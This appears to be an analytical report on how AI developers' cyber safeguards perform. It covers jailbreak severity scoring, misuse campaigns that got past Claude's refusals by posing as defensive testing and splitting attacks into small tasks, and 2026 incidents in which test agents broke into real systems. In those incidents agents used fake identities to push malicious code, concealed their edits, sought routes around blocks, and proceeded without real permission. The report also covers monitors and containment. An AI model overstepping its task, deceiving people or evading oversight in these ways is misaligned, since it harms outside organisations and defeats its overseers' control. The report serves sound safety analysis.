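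Adding the scores makes jailbreaks easy to compare, but it can hide why each one is dangerous. A jailbreak that any novice can find but that gives only modest help could get the same total as one that took experts weeks to find and gives complete exploits. The first needs a quick fix because many people may use it, while the second is more worrying if a capable group finds it. Publishing the four scores along with the total would show this difference.

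OpenAI's criteria for Astra are similar to the first two questions but include less about how easily others could find or use a jailbreak. The common rating system that OpenAI is working on with industry partners would make outside findings much easier to compare, if companies apply it consistently. A company has an interest in rating its own model's jailbreaks low, so someone independent should at least check the serious cases.

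### From a report to a repair

Severity matters to outside researchers partly because it influences how fast a company responds. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Adam Gleave writes that companies listen to reports but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee action. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, so he has a professional interest in better access for testers. But his complaint also suggests that less well-connected researchers may fare worse.

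He says OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with definite ways to report jailbreaks. Anthropic has since said it would open a programme on HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws, where researchers could submit possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. OpenAI has a team that responds to new findings around the clock.

A team that is always on duty can start repairs quickly, but OpenAI doesn't say in its accounts of its tests how long a repair usually takes. The most useful figure would be the time from the first report of a jailbreak until an outside tester confirms that it and close variants no longer work. The measure should include outside confirmation because a developer can finish repairs before anyone outside has confirmed that they work, as OpenAI had when it released GPT-5.5.

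### Counting the cost to legitimate users

The quickest way to fix almost any jailbreak is to block more requests. Red-teamers who report only successful attacks would count this as an improvement even if it stopped defenders from doing their work, so the same configuration also has to pass a test on legitimate requests.

OpenAI publishes such figures for tasks that defenders need. The table compares ordinary access with Daybreak Blue, the tier for approved defenders.

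| Share of tasks completed | GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | GPT-6 Astra, ordinary | GPT-6 Astra, Blue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Creating an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Authorized attack exercises | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Astra completes most of this work under Blue, so the safeguards account for nearly all of its failures under ordinary access. Much of this blocking is deliberate, but unapproved defenders still lose the help. Blue also offers much more than OpenAI's test of advanced requests suggested. Astra completes only 3.5% of the requests in that test, even with Blue access.

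A test of Astra's biological safeguards by SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, shows that safeguards that stop more harmful requests can also stop more harmless ones. Astra's safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio wanted them to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. They also stopped 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from 1%. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how rare harmful requests are in practice.

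## What difference has the stack made to real attackers?

Unlike red-teamers, real attackers don't tell the developer when they break a safeguard. Most of what is known about actual misuse therefore comes from developers' own reports on operations they discovered and stopped.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into organizations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

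Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at times performing several operations per second.

Claude's refusals were the first safeguard to fail. The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive testing. Their software also divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, so checking any single exchange would reveal little. Brown and colleagues had tested much the same weakness in the laboratory.

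Anthropic writes that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. It doesn't say which system detected the campaign, but persistence is visible in a record of activity over time, not in one conversation. That supports OpenAI's view that developers should judge risk by campaign. Over the ten days after detection, Anthropic mapped the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations and coordinated with the authorities.

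It's hard to say whether this was quick, because Anthropic doesn't report how long the campaign had been running before it was detected. But ten days is long compared with the pace of the attack. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to get from scanning a target to a foothold inside it. In another, it took two to six hours to copy a database and sort the contents. An account that Anthropic identified on the eighth day could have finished many such jobs by then. Evidence also suggests that the group passed its access to targets on to other teams, and a ban from Claude wouldn't have removed that access.

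Claude's own mistakes slowed the attackers too. It exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. A developer can't count these mistakes as a safeguard, because they should become less common as models improve.

Outside experts have good reasons to doubt parts of this account and little information to check it against. Anthropic doesn't name the victims, gives little of the evidence for its attribution, and doesn't list the network addresses or file signatures that would let other defenders look for the same intruders. Its estimate of 80 to 90% is based on the volume and timing of requests, so it may understate the human role. An operator who picks a target and approves a theft makes very few requests but takes the most important decisions. The group also relied mostly on standard open-source tools, so a sceptic could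 see the campaign as well-organized automation. The description of how the safeguards failed is easier to believe, because a company has little reason to invent its own failures.

### Later cases and stolen access

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It reports that GTG-1002's way of working has since spread to criminals and people acting alone. The table lists four of the cases.

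| Operation | Suspected operators | Extent of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian state-linked spies | Over 20 organizations targeted; email stolen from at least eight |
| GTG-50014 | Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion | Data of about 200 organizations taken through one software supplier |
| GTG-10007 | A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organizations targeted; over a dozen possible zero-day flaws found in one month |
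| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking political activist | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets |

Anthropic disrupted all four, meaning that it ended the attackers' use of Claude, but only after they had done considerable damage.

Several of these attackers got around account enforcement by using other people's accounts. The activist worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, which are secret codes that let a company's software use a model and bill the company for it. One ShinyHunters affiliate used a victim's key for about three weeks. Anthropic points out that a stolen key gives the thief free computing power and makes the activity look like the owner's. The thief also gets the owner's clean record and loses nothing of her own when the developer blocks the key. Anthropic stresses that the thieves took these keys from its customers and didn't break into its own systems.

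Other groups open new accounts faster than developers can close them. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, May 2026) describes China-linked groups that used or tried to use tools to register accounts automatically and to pool accounts from several AI companies. In the earlier calculation, an attacker needed only 14 accounts to cancel the effect of a ban.

Google Threat Intelligence Group also found what it believes is the first zero-day exploit that attackers developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it against many targets at once, but Google told the software's maker about the flaw and may have prevented the attack. The exploit bypasses two-factor authentication (a second login check), but only if the attacker already has a valid password. Google inferred the use of AI from the style of the code, which included a made-up severity score. It doesn't think the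 criminals used Gemini, in which case Gemini's safeguards could not have stopped them.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published that autumn, was more reassuring. It reported that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and concluded that attackers were gaining speed from OpenAI's models but no new offensive abilities. That distinction matters little to victims, and the 2026 cases make it less reassuring. Anthropic agrees that none of its cases depended on a wholly new technique, but one person with an AI agent can now do work that used to take a skilled team.

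A single developer may also see only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different companies' models at different stages. Each company's monitors could then correctly classify its part as harmless-looking technical work, and no company could reconstruct the whole operation from its own account history.

### The suspension of Fable 5

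In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how much a weakness in the safeguards mattered.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. The same day, it gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government placed export controls on both models three days later, which required the company to cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

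The government acted after it learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic complained the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. In a statement quoted in Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?*, the company said that recalling models on such grounds would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

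Anthropic accepted that the bypass worked but disputed its severity. It gave the same tasks to other models and found that several weaker ones, including GPT-5.5, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. An attacker would therefore have gained nothing from using Fable 5 for those tasks.

Anthropic also said it had expected jailbreaks of this kind. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so someone who gets slightly past them should get only low-risk help. It made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In Anthropic's view, the Amazon researchers got into this margin but not past it.

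That reading is plausible, but Anthropic's comparison with weaker models supports only part of it. It shows that the examples in the report weren't dangerous. It is weaker evidence about whether the same technique could have enabled attacks on harder targets, where Fable 5 might have succeeded and Haiku 4.5 would have failed.

Before the model returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and tells the user. Anthropic also promised to expand the government's early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to notify the government promptly of significant jailbreaks. CAISI, the government's testing body, had examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered them "extraordinarily strong".

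The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model came back the next day. Mythos 5 returned only to approved US organizations. The new classifier interrupts harmless programming more often than the old one did, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* also notes.

Anthropic doesn't report that any attacker used the bypass. Defenders lost the model for 19 days and then got back a version that blocks more of their ordinary work. If the bypass was as minor as Anthropic believes, the response did more harm than the bypass. The government may have had information that made the bypass look more serious, but Anthropic's account doesn't include any.

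### Why the cases don't give a success rate

Nobody can work out from the published cases what share of attackers the safeguards stop, because the total number of attackers is unknown.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The number of bans doesn't show what share of malicious accounts Anthropic caught, since 832 would be 83% of 1,000 such accounts but only 8% of 10,000. It also doesn't distinguish accounts banned before a theft from those banned afterwards, and a group with 20 banned accounts adds 20 to the count.

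Threat reports may also omit some of the safeguards' successes, such as when a would-be attacker meets a refusal, gives up and never comes back. Leaving out these cases could make the safeguards look worse than they are, while leaving out undetected attacks could make them look better.

Developers also choose what to publish. Anthropic writes that its cases are the most notable and novel it found, not typical misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) lists case studies of scams, covert influence operations and "virtual targeting", but no case study's title describes a break-in to a computer network. That may reflect what OpenAI found that winter, or only what it decided to write about. Companies have an interest in publicizing operations they caught, but they sometimes have a good reason to withhold others, such as an unfinished investigation.

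None of the cyber cases in Anthropic's report involved Fable or Mythos models, and the company points to their stronger safeguards as the reason. But Fable 5 was available for only about two of the nine months that the report covers, and Mythos models went to vetted users. Attackers may have had little opportunity to use either, or Anthropic may not have found those who did. One group that Anthropic caught copying its models did use a model of this class, so the access restrictions didn't always work.

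A better estimate would need cases that someone found without the developer's monitors. If security firms working from victims' computers traced 50 attacks to one company's model, and the company had already detected 30 of them, that would suggest it detects about 60% of attacks of that kind. Developers already learn of some cases from outside tips, one of which led Anthropic to a Russian influence operation. But investigators would have to identify the model each attacker used, which is difficult from the victim's side. Google, for example, could say only that the zero-day exploit it reported probably came from an AI model other than Gemini.

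### Where attackers can go instead

Even if a developer knew it had blocked an attacker, it wouldn't know whether the attack had continued, because the attacker could have switched to an open-weight model. Attackers can run these models on their own computers, without monitoring or account rules, and can often train away the refusals.

How much an attacker loses by switching to an open-weight model depends on how far those models lag behind the frontier. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the gap at four to seven months, based on two leading Chinese models. The institute had earlier measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

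| Open-weight model | On 70 short cyber tasks | On The Last Ones, a simulated network attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Comparable to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | Gets as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Does worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

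GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI released with its full cyber stack. Four months later, anyone could download a model that did about as well on the short tasks. The gap was wider on the longer attack. For DeepSeek V4-Pro, it was wider than the headline range suggests, because Sonnet 4.5 wasn't at the frontier of cyber ability even when it was new. AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, so it treats the result on the longer attack as weaker evidence.

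The open-weight models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, one long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Refusals hardly hindered the testers.

AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller than it estimated. The estimate also describes only past gaps. Two closed models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and it doesn't claim that open-weight developers will match those jumps as quickly. If the same gap applied to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between January and April 2027.

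Some attackers have already switched to open-weight models, which they can run out of sight of commercial monitoring. SiliconANGLE reports that Google's threat researchers observed suspected China-linked attackers running these models inside cloud systems they had broken into. According to SecurityBrief Asia's report on Google's research, attackers use both commercial and open-weight models, but Google has not yet seen them run fully autonomous zero-day attacks.

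Other attackers still work hard to get access to commercial models. One criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, and Anthropic reports that the group's stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, which it failed to get. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports Google's finding that underground prices for compromised AI accounts more than doubled in 2026. Bans and identity checks may have made these accounts scarcer, but growing demand would also raise prices. Either way, attackers wouldn't pay more for the accounts if free models served them equally well, though they may be paying partly for computing power and a false identity rather than a better model.

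Stealing a model's weights, the parameters that make it work, would close the gap at once. The thief would have the newest model without the developer's monitors, and could train away its refusals as with any open-weight model. Copying a model through distillation is slower. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Anthropic accuses Chinese developers, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models. The accusation doesn't establish that their models learned cyber skills this way. If they did, the copying of commercial models would be shortening the delay that those models' safeguards depend on.

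### Is a delay of a few months worth having?

UK AISI regards the gap as time to prepare. Defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. On this view, a stack only has to make dangerous abilities hard for attackers to obtain for a few months.

Critics of the safeguards argue that they burden defenders, who follow the rules, while determined attackers go elsewhere. On this view, defenders would be better off with AI agents that can attack systems, so that they find the weaknesses before attackers do. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) represents this position.

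Both sides could be right about different attackers, so it helps to weigh the delay for attackers against the burden on defenders in one calculation. Suppose a new model lets people find a certain number of flaws, and defenders with unrestricted access fix half of the remaining ones every two months. Attackers would start looking on the same day as defenders without safeguards and several months later with them, but the restrictions may also slow defenders down.

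Exposure here means the number of unfixed flaws, added up over all the time that attackers can search for them. If defenders fix half of what remains every *h* months and attackers start *L* months late, exposure is proportional to

*h* × 0.5^(*L*/*h*)

The table gives the result as a percentage of the exposure without safeguards.

| Attackers' delay | Defenders still fix half every 2 months | Slowed to every 3 months | Slowed to every 4 months |
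|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 150% | 200% |
| 4 months | 25% | 60% | 100% |
| 7 months | 9% | 30% | 59% |

A four-month delay cuts exposure by three quarters if the safeguards don't slow defenders at all, but the benefit disappears if they make defenders half as fast. For an attacker who already has an equally good model, or a stolen key that gets her past the safeguards, the first row applies and any burden on defenders has no offsetting benefit.

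The model is crude because it assumes that all flaws are equally dangerous, that no new ones appear and that every attacker waits the same time. But it shows what would have to be true for each side to be right.

The buying-time argument holds only if the closed model offers attackers something they can't already get and the safeguards withhold it for most of the time before other models catch up. Attackers' efforts to reach new Claude models support the first condition. The second is more doubtful, because UK AISI's testers repeatedly found universal jailbreaks within hours and real attackers worked for weeks using stolen keys. Defenders must also use the time, which they can do only if the people who maintain important software can use the restricted model or have someone run it for them.

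The critics' argument depends on attackers being able to switch models easily and on safeguards slowing defenders considerably. A skilled group can switch easily, but at least for long attacks, it has to settle for abilities that lag behind the newest models. The safeguards clearly burdened the students Campbell and colleagues studied, and the users who got worse service after Fable 5's return. Trusted access is supposed to remove that burden for defenders who qualify, so the critics' argument is strongest for those who can't get approval and weaker for a large software company with its own Daybreak account.

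The critics' conclusion also doesn't follow for every attacker. An opportunist who uses whichever model is easiest may give up or do worse work when it refuses, even if a spy agency would switch to another model. Removing the safeguards because they can't stop the agency would help the opportunist too.

How much a four-month delay helps defenders depends largely on how quickly they can install fixes. A browser maker can send a fix to most of its users within days, so four months is plenty. A hospital may run equipment that it can update only once a year, and would still be exposed when an open-weight model caught up.

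## Does the stack work when the model itself acts without authorization?

The safeguards described so far assume that a person is trying to misuse the model. But in 2026, while working on security tests, models from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

### Why most of the layers don't apply

The threat model in OpenAI's system card for Astra includes cases where the model itself gains substantial unauthorized access, evades a safety or security control, or acts against someone's live system without explicit permission from a trusted user.

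Suppose an engineer asks an agent to test her company's mail server. The agent gets stuck, notices that a supplier keeps useful passwords on another machine, and breaks into that machine. Banning the engineer would punish someone who did nothing wrong, and an identity check would only confirm that she works for the company. Her request was legitimate, so the model had no reason to refuse it. Only a safeguard that examines the agent's later actions or blocks its access to the supplier's machine could prevent the break-in.

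Monitors for misuse also examine a model's unauthorized actions, but developers often switch them off when they measure how well a model can attack. Otherwise, the monitors could block a dangerous model's attacks and make it look harmless. These tests therefore combine a capable model, a hard offensive task and few safeguards. They also take place before release, when the protections meant for customers may not be ready.

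### The incidents of summer 2026

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. The agents were working on ExploitGym, the test of turning known flaws into working exploits, and its hardest problems were central to the incident. Drawing on what it observed, OpenAI has since begun testing how agents with separate tasks find one another and coordinate. In 43% of a sample of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs on very similar problems, the model speculated about whether other agents were present and whether it could contact them.

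The safeguards that OpenAI applies to its customers weren't active during the test, and the isolation failed. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations' systems during security tests, and it later disclosed a fourth incident. Anthropic reports that all four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. The models ran without the cyber safeguards included in the released versions. Training a model to respect its limits helps less when, as here, the model has false information about where it is.

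Anthropic then searched a large set of transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This result is reassuring, but finding four known cases is only limited evidence of how many unknown ones such a search would miss.

UK AISI has published the most detailed account, of an incident it caused itself. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

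These numbers are a poor measure of how often each model misbehaves, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts.

In the most serious case, an agent attempted a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people's programs rely on. It proposed the code to a real open-source project, researched its maintainers, and used invented identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

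AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. The agents were still isolated from AISI's other systems, and none tried to break that isolation. AISI's general security monitoring raised an alarm on 28 July, when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour.

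The unauthorized activity had begun on 25 July, however, so some of it went unnoticed for up to three days. AISI had no monitor designed to check the agents' actions in real time. People outside the institute limited the damage in the meantime. A maintainer spotted and rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public who suspected it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledges that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

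Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second organization disclosed further cases on the same day as AISI, and that the models sometimes compromised outside systems.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, isn't surprised that agents attacked real targets, since AISI had given them open internet access and removed the classifiers. Those conditions explain why little stopped the agents, but not why they went beyond their task. AISI thinks the task's difficulty contributed, because a mistake in some prompts led agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But agents also went beyond their task in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

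According to OpenAI's account of the same tests, the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. But AISI hadn't explicitly told the agents not to use the internet for anything else, because it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction.

### Would OpenAI's usual safeguards have prevented the attack?

OpenAI believes that the production safeguards it had in July would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. It bases this on its own retrospective tests, but its announcement doesn't include the tests' design or results.

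The claim is plausible. Under ordinary access, GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 5% of tasks that asked for an exploit to prove that a flaw was real, so agents with the same safeguards probably would not have reached Hugging Face. They would probably have made little progress on ExploitGym either, since the whole test consists of writing exploits. In that case, the safeguards would have prevented the attack mainly by making the test impossible.

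This is good news for OpenAI's customers, whose agents run with those safeguards on. It doesn't solve the problem for the company's testers, who still need to know how dangerous a model is without them. They need a safeguard that lets an agent attack the practice target but nothing else. A misuse monitor checks whether an action is dangerous, but nearly every permitted action in ExploitGym is dangerous, so the safeguard there has to check whether the agent has permission.

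Retrospective tests can also overstate protection if they replay what the agents did in July. A replay can show that a monitor would have blocked the recorded attack, but a live agent might then have tried another route. In later tests, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol often looks for other routes when something blocks it.

### Training the model to stay within its limits

OpenAI regards the model's training as the main safeguard against unauthorized action. While training Astra, it penalized cheating and unauthorized acts across all kinds of tasks. It then tested the model without its usual monitors. The table gives the share of cases in which each model misbehaved.

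| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tried to get around an automated reviewer that had rejected a command | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a decoy target during a very hard exploit task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Seriously overstepped in simulated coding work at OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |

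OpenAI designed the decoy test after the attack on Hugging Face. It took the hardest ExploitGym problems and hid a second copy of the prize in the surrounding systems. An agent could get that copy only by breaking into something outside its assignment. Breaking into the decoy took real effort but was much easier than solving the assigned problem.

In a slightly updated version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden decoy in 59.6% of runs and succeeded in 53% of all runs. It solved the assigned problem in 0.3%. Astra never attacked the decoy, even though that was an easier way to get a prize. It solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs and failed in the rest.

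OpenAI says it didn't build training exercises to match this test, which makes the result better evidence that the training carries over to new situations. But the test used only two kinds of decoy, and OpenAI cautions that finding no attacks on them doesn't prove that Astra would stay within every limit. The 19% in the table supports that caution, because those cases, though mostly low-stakes, show that Astra still sometimes tries to work around barriers.

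A model may also behave better because it suspects a test. Apollo Research, an organization that studies deception by AI models, evaluated Astra for OpenAI and found that the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in about half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo therefore concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence in either direction. In the decoy test, much of Astra's reasoning about being evaluated concerned whether the task was impossible on purpose.

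The coding simulation is closer to ordinary work. OpenAI had each model continue 54,218 past tasks from its own staff and used a monitor to look for serious overstepping. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages without asking. In another, Astra altered a safeguard that allowed only approved code to go live.

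A rate of 34 in 54,218 is about one task in 1,600. At that rate, a company that gave its agents 100,000 similar tasks a day would see about 63 such cases. Most would presumably do far less damage than a break-in at another company, but there would be too many to rely on training alone.

### AISI's simulation of a supply-chain attack

UK AISI tested an early version of Astra in a situation modelled on the summer's supply-chain attacks. The agent received a difficult security exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be available by accident. Everything was simulated, with other language models producing the results of the agent's commands, so it could not reach any real system.

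Astra sometimes did much the same as Mythos 5 had done for real. It wrote malicious code for an open-source project outside the exercise, created false identities to deceive the developers, and made useful contributions first to win their trust. OpenAI included these findings in the system card it published at launch, with the following counts:

| What the instructions said about the internet | Runs with this behaviour | Share |
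|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing explicit | 60 of 499 | 12% |
| Access more explicitly forbidden | 2 of 500 | 0.4% |

On 28 September, AISI published its own report, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. AISI concluded that Astra carries out such attacks more often than previous OpenAI models.

That is hard to reconcile with the decoy test, where Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The most likely reason is that the two tests offered different targets. The decoy was part of the test's own infrastructure, while AISI's agent could reach what looked like the whole internet and had no explicit rule about using it. Training a model to leave one kind of target alone doesn't necessarily teach it to leave another alone. Ability may also matter, since a more capable model can carry an elaborate attack further.

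In a group of runs that were especially likely to produce unauthorized actions, Astra's reasoning considered the scope of the task every time, so it didn't simply overlook the limits. It asked the user for permission in 81% of cases, according to OpenAI's summary of the findings, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of these cases, its reasoning had identified the messages as automated. An agent that asks and then continues without a real answer gives its user little control, and a user who sees the question might well assume that the agent is waiting for a reply.

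The main objection to the finding is that Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in it. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real, the result is much weaker evidence of danger. AISI acknowledges this and is investigating it, but notes that in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before attacking real systems. A model that attacks only when it believes its environment is simulated could therefore still attack real systems by mistake.

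Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticizes OpenAI for omitting the outside findings from its launch announcement, which presented Astra as much better behaved than Sol. The system card included them, along with the more favourable result that AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

One clearer rule about internet access cut the behaviour by a factor of about 30, with almost no effort. The behaviour still occurred in two cases out of 500, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.4%. A tester who runs thousands of agents should expect some of them to ignore the rule, and needs a way to stop them.

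### Monitoring the agent's reasoning and actions

For Astra, OpenAI introduced a monitor that looks for unauthorized behaviour by the model. It examines the model's written reasoning, its actions, and the conversation's inputs and outputs, and compares them with what the user intended. For example, if an engineer asks for a test of her mail server and the agent starts copying a supplier's files, the copying doesn't match her request, even if the files look ordinary.

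When the monitor detects a potentially serious problem, it can pause or end the conversation. In ChatGPT and Codex, a user may be able to review what the agent did and let it continue. In the API, the task stops instead. Business customers can also have alerts sent to their own security staff. Inside OpenAI, a similar system monitors all work in which Astra uses tools, including training and testing, and alerts people who can shut the work down.

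The monitor runs while the agent keeps working, so the agent may take several more actions before anything stops it. This delay does little harm if the agent is still exploring a network, but a single action can publish a malicious package or send stolen data. OpenAI acknowledges that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes and that the monitor may miss some misbehaviour.

Codex also has a second model that reviews certain commands before the agent can run them outside its restricted workspace, and can reject them. This prevents harm instead of interrupting it, but checking every action would slow the agent down, so the review makes most sense for steps that nobody can undo.

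OpenAI's tests suggest that the monitor can catch blatant attacks. When the company ordered Astra to attack the decoy, a monitor with access to its reasoning and actions detected every successful attack. An attack on a server leaves plain evidence in the agent's commands, whatever its reasoning contains. Subtler misbehaviour is harder to recognize because it can look like an honest mistake.

Astra's written reasoning is also harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI concludes that it must keep relying mainly on the model's training and develop checks that don't depend on written reasoning. The accuracy figures for such monitors also need careful interpretation. In November, AISI published a case study of how one component of the evaluations behind these figures can undermine claims that a monitor is reliable.

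Transformer, a publication about AI, sees the monitor as a sign that OpenAI is worried about how Astra will behave outside tests. OpenAI's own description is fairly similar. It calls the monitor a second layer of defence and hopes to train future models well enough that they never trigger it.

### Containing the model during development

Training and monitoring would matter less if an agent couldn't reach anything outside its test. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to strengthen the underlying systems. It held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra longer than that. It restarted a large one on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments when it described these changes in September.

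The new controls are meant to keep a break-in at one point from giving an agent access to the internet or the rest of OpenAI's network. OpenAI also protects Astra from theft by encrypting saved copies of the model and restricting who can use them.

Isolating models gets harder as they improve, because the isolation depends on software and these models are good at finding software flaws. OpenAI measured this with 22 challenges based on components like those in its own systems, such as programs that run code, read files or filter outgoing traffic. Astra broke into ten of them and GPT-5.6 Sol into one. All but one of the flaws were previously unknown.

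OpenAI says its security doesn't depend on these components, because further barriers surround them, including operating systems and hardened virtual machines. But in a separate test, Astra found a way to take full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours. Such barriers may therefore only delay a persistent agent. The delay still helps if a monitor detects the attempt and someone ends the run in time, as AISI's staff did within an hour of their alarm.

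AISI drew similar lessons from its own incident. It is building detailed network controls into its simulated networks, so that an agent can download a tool without being able to contact strangers. It is also building monitors that can block an action as it happens, and it will require staff to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. These changes address the two gaps that let its agents act for days, and none of them depends on how well a developer has trained the model.

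OpenAI also doesn't let its staff use a new Astra model as a coding agent until the model passes tests of how well it stays within limits. Even then, only a restricted group can use it at first. This matters because a company's own agents may have access to its code, passwords and internal services, which an outside attacker would have to break in to reach.

Such a check can't protect the tests themselves, because a new model has to take them before anyone knows whether it will pass. The summer's incidents all happened during tests. The isolation and monitoring therefore have to be working before the first run, on the assumption that the model will fail.

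## What would show that a stack is good enough to release a model?

OpenAI's rules allow it to release a model with High or Critical cyber ability only if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what that means in practice. But test scores alone can't show that safeguards meet this standard, because someone still has to argue from the scores that the risk is acceptable.

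### OpenAI's argument for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI put its argument for GPT-5.3-Codex into one sentence of the system card. The company accepted that someone might discover an unknown universal jailbreak after release, and gave three main reasons for thinking the risk was low enough:

1. Universal jailbreaks will be hard to find.
2. Users who find one will still face detection and enforcement.
3. OpenAI expects to learn of public jailbreaks and respond to them through its bug bounty and rapid repair programmes.

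Most people won't get a jailbreak if finding one is difficult, and quick repairs limit the damage if someone posts one online. If a capable group finds a jailbreak and keeps it secret, only detection and enforcement can still limit the damage.

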